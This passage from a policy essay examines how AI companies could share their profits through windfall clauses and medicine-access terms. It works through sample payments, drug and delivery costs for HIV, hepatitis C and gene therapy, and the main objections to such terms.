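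In one illustrative version, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output. It then gives 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, payments start at profits of $120 billion, which few companies have ever earned in a year. A company with profits of $200 billion would owe:

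0.01 × ($200 billion − $120 billion) = $800 million

With profits of $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion, most of it from the 20% band.

No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. Even if one did, the money might come too late for people who are ill now. It might never come if competition kept AI companies' profits low while drug companies and other customers kept most of the gains. A company could also move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. A windfall fund would still have to buy medicines at whatever price their owners charged, so it could not replace access terms.

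Later proposals deal with sharing between countries. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. Other researchers have distinguished between sharing these inputs, sharing access to finished AI systems and sharing the money those systems earn. Sharing inputs or access could help a chemist in Accra find a drug, but the health system would still need money to pay nurses to give it to patients.

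### What the money would buy

Three medicines show how much the price matters. The figures cover only the drugs.

| Medicine | People | Price per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir, generic | 20 million | $40 a year | $800 million a year |
| Hepatitis C cure, generic | 47 million | $60 | $2.8 billion once |
| Gene therapy at Casgevy's US list price | About 1,270 | $2.2 million | $2.8 billion once |

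Treating 1,270 people with the gene therapy costs as much as buying the hepatitis C cure for everyone in the world who has the disease. After that, treating the 900,000 people who catch it each year would cost $54 million annually. OpenAI's $25 billion pledge would cover the first round of pills almost nine times over. But at Gilead's original price of $84,000, those 47 million courses would cost $3.9 trillion, more than any AI company could give. A clause that lowers the price is therefore worth far more than a larger donation.

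Delivery would add a lot to these totals. About 36 million people with hepatitis C don't know they have it. Finding one patient took 40 tests in Egypt and 160 in Rwanda. At those rates and $1 a test, finding all 36 million people would cost between $1.4 billion and $5.8 billion, raising the total to between $4.3 billion and $8.6 billion. This excludes clinic visits and the laboratory test that confirms an infection.

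For lenacapavir, the $40 pays for the injections but not for the starter tablets, HIV tests or staff. HIV treatment gives a rough idea of these other costs. Based on the projected drug cost for 2026 and total funding in 2025, generic drugs would make up less than 30% of all HIV funding in low- and middle-income countries. If the injections made up the same share of lenacapavir's total cost, protecting 20 million people would cost close to $3 billion a year.

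Clinics could not spend that much money on injections immediately. CHAI expects 1.3 million to 3 million people to use long-acting HIV prevention in 2027, and their injections would cost $52 million to $120 million at the generic price. A donor with $800 million to spend next year would do better to put much of it into testing, staff and outreach, so that more people could start injections the year after.

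### Objections

Drug companies may refuse to work with an AI company that sets conditions. Boro and colleagues found that poor engagement from industry was the largest barrier to universities' access policies. They also found that some companies call the terms onerous or complain that funders impose different versions. Some universities have weakened or avoided such terms for fear of losing partners.

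But companies have less to lose than this suggests. Most of their profit comes from rich countries, where the terms would not affect prices. Many universities in Britain and the United States have already put the flexible access plan into their exclusive licences, and University College London's licensing office reported that a public commitment to access strengthened its position in negotiations. AI companies could reduce the paperwork by all using the same short clause. The hardest bargaining would be over middle-income countries such as Brazil and China, where drug companies expect to earn money. An AI company might have to accept tiered pricing there to get generic licences for poorer countries.

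Others object that distributing medicines is a job for governments. A technology company has no mandate to decide whether Kenya should spend money on HIV or on cancer, and its priorities may change with its share price. This is a good reason for AI companies to give money through Gavi, the Global Fund or health ministries instead of running their own programmes. It is a weaker argument against access terms, which lower the price governments pay and leave them to decide what to buy. Malawi's government also has no say in a contract between an American AI company and a Swiss drugmaker. The US government could tax AI profits, but it would not have to spend any of the money in Malawi.

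A promise made today could also turn out badly, because nobody knows what the medicines will be. A price cap suitable for a pill could make a gene therapy impossible to sell. The list of excluded countries in AstraZeneca's contract shows how an early definition can leave people out. But a company that waits until it has a successful product will have much more to lose by agreeing.

The existing models suggest a compromise. A company could commit at the start to the terms that don't depend on the product, such as a licence for poorer countries, a duty to register the product there and a step-in right. It could agree to set the price later by a fixed method, such as audited cost plus 10%. The Gates Foundation's clauses can be changed if circumstances change, but the grantee has to convince the foundation that the change would be better for patients. An AI company that could revise its own promise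 would similarly need to convince someone who doesn't own its shares.
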